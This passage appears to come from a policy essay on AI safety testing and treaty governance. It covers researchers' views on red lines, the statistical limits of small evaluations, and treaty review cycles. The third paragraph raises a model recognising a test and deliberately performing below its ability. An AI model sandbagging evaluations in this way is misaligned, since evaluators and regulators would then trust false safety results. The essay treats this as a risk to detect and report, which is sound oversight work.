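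Even a strict default may be a bad test. The researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether red lines, thresholds that trigger a strong response, are a good way to govern AI. One warned that setting them too early could hold back useful development. Another said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it relates to the underlying risk. A third called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". That would also describe a default protocol, because everyone can see what it requires, but it can't adapt when a model does something the drafters did not expect.

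A bad test may be worse than none if people believe the result. A company whose model failed all 10 attempts at a dangerous task could advertise that the model had passed an international safety test. But at the usual 95 percent confidence level, 10 failures in 10 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26 percent, and 40 failures in 40 attempts with a rate of up to 7 percent. Evaluators should therefore have to print this upper limit next to every result.

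The figure would not help if the model had recognised the test and performed below its ability. Evaluators who suspect this should be able to say so in the report without the parties' permission. *Article XIV* has the parties review their treaty every three years, which is too slow for test methods that can become useless within a year. A yearly review would give the parties a regular chance to replace a discredited test, but a state whose companies pass it easily may still vote to keep it.
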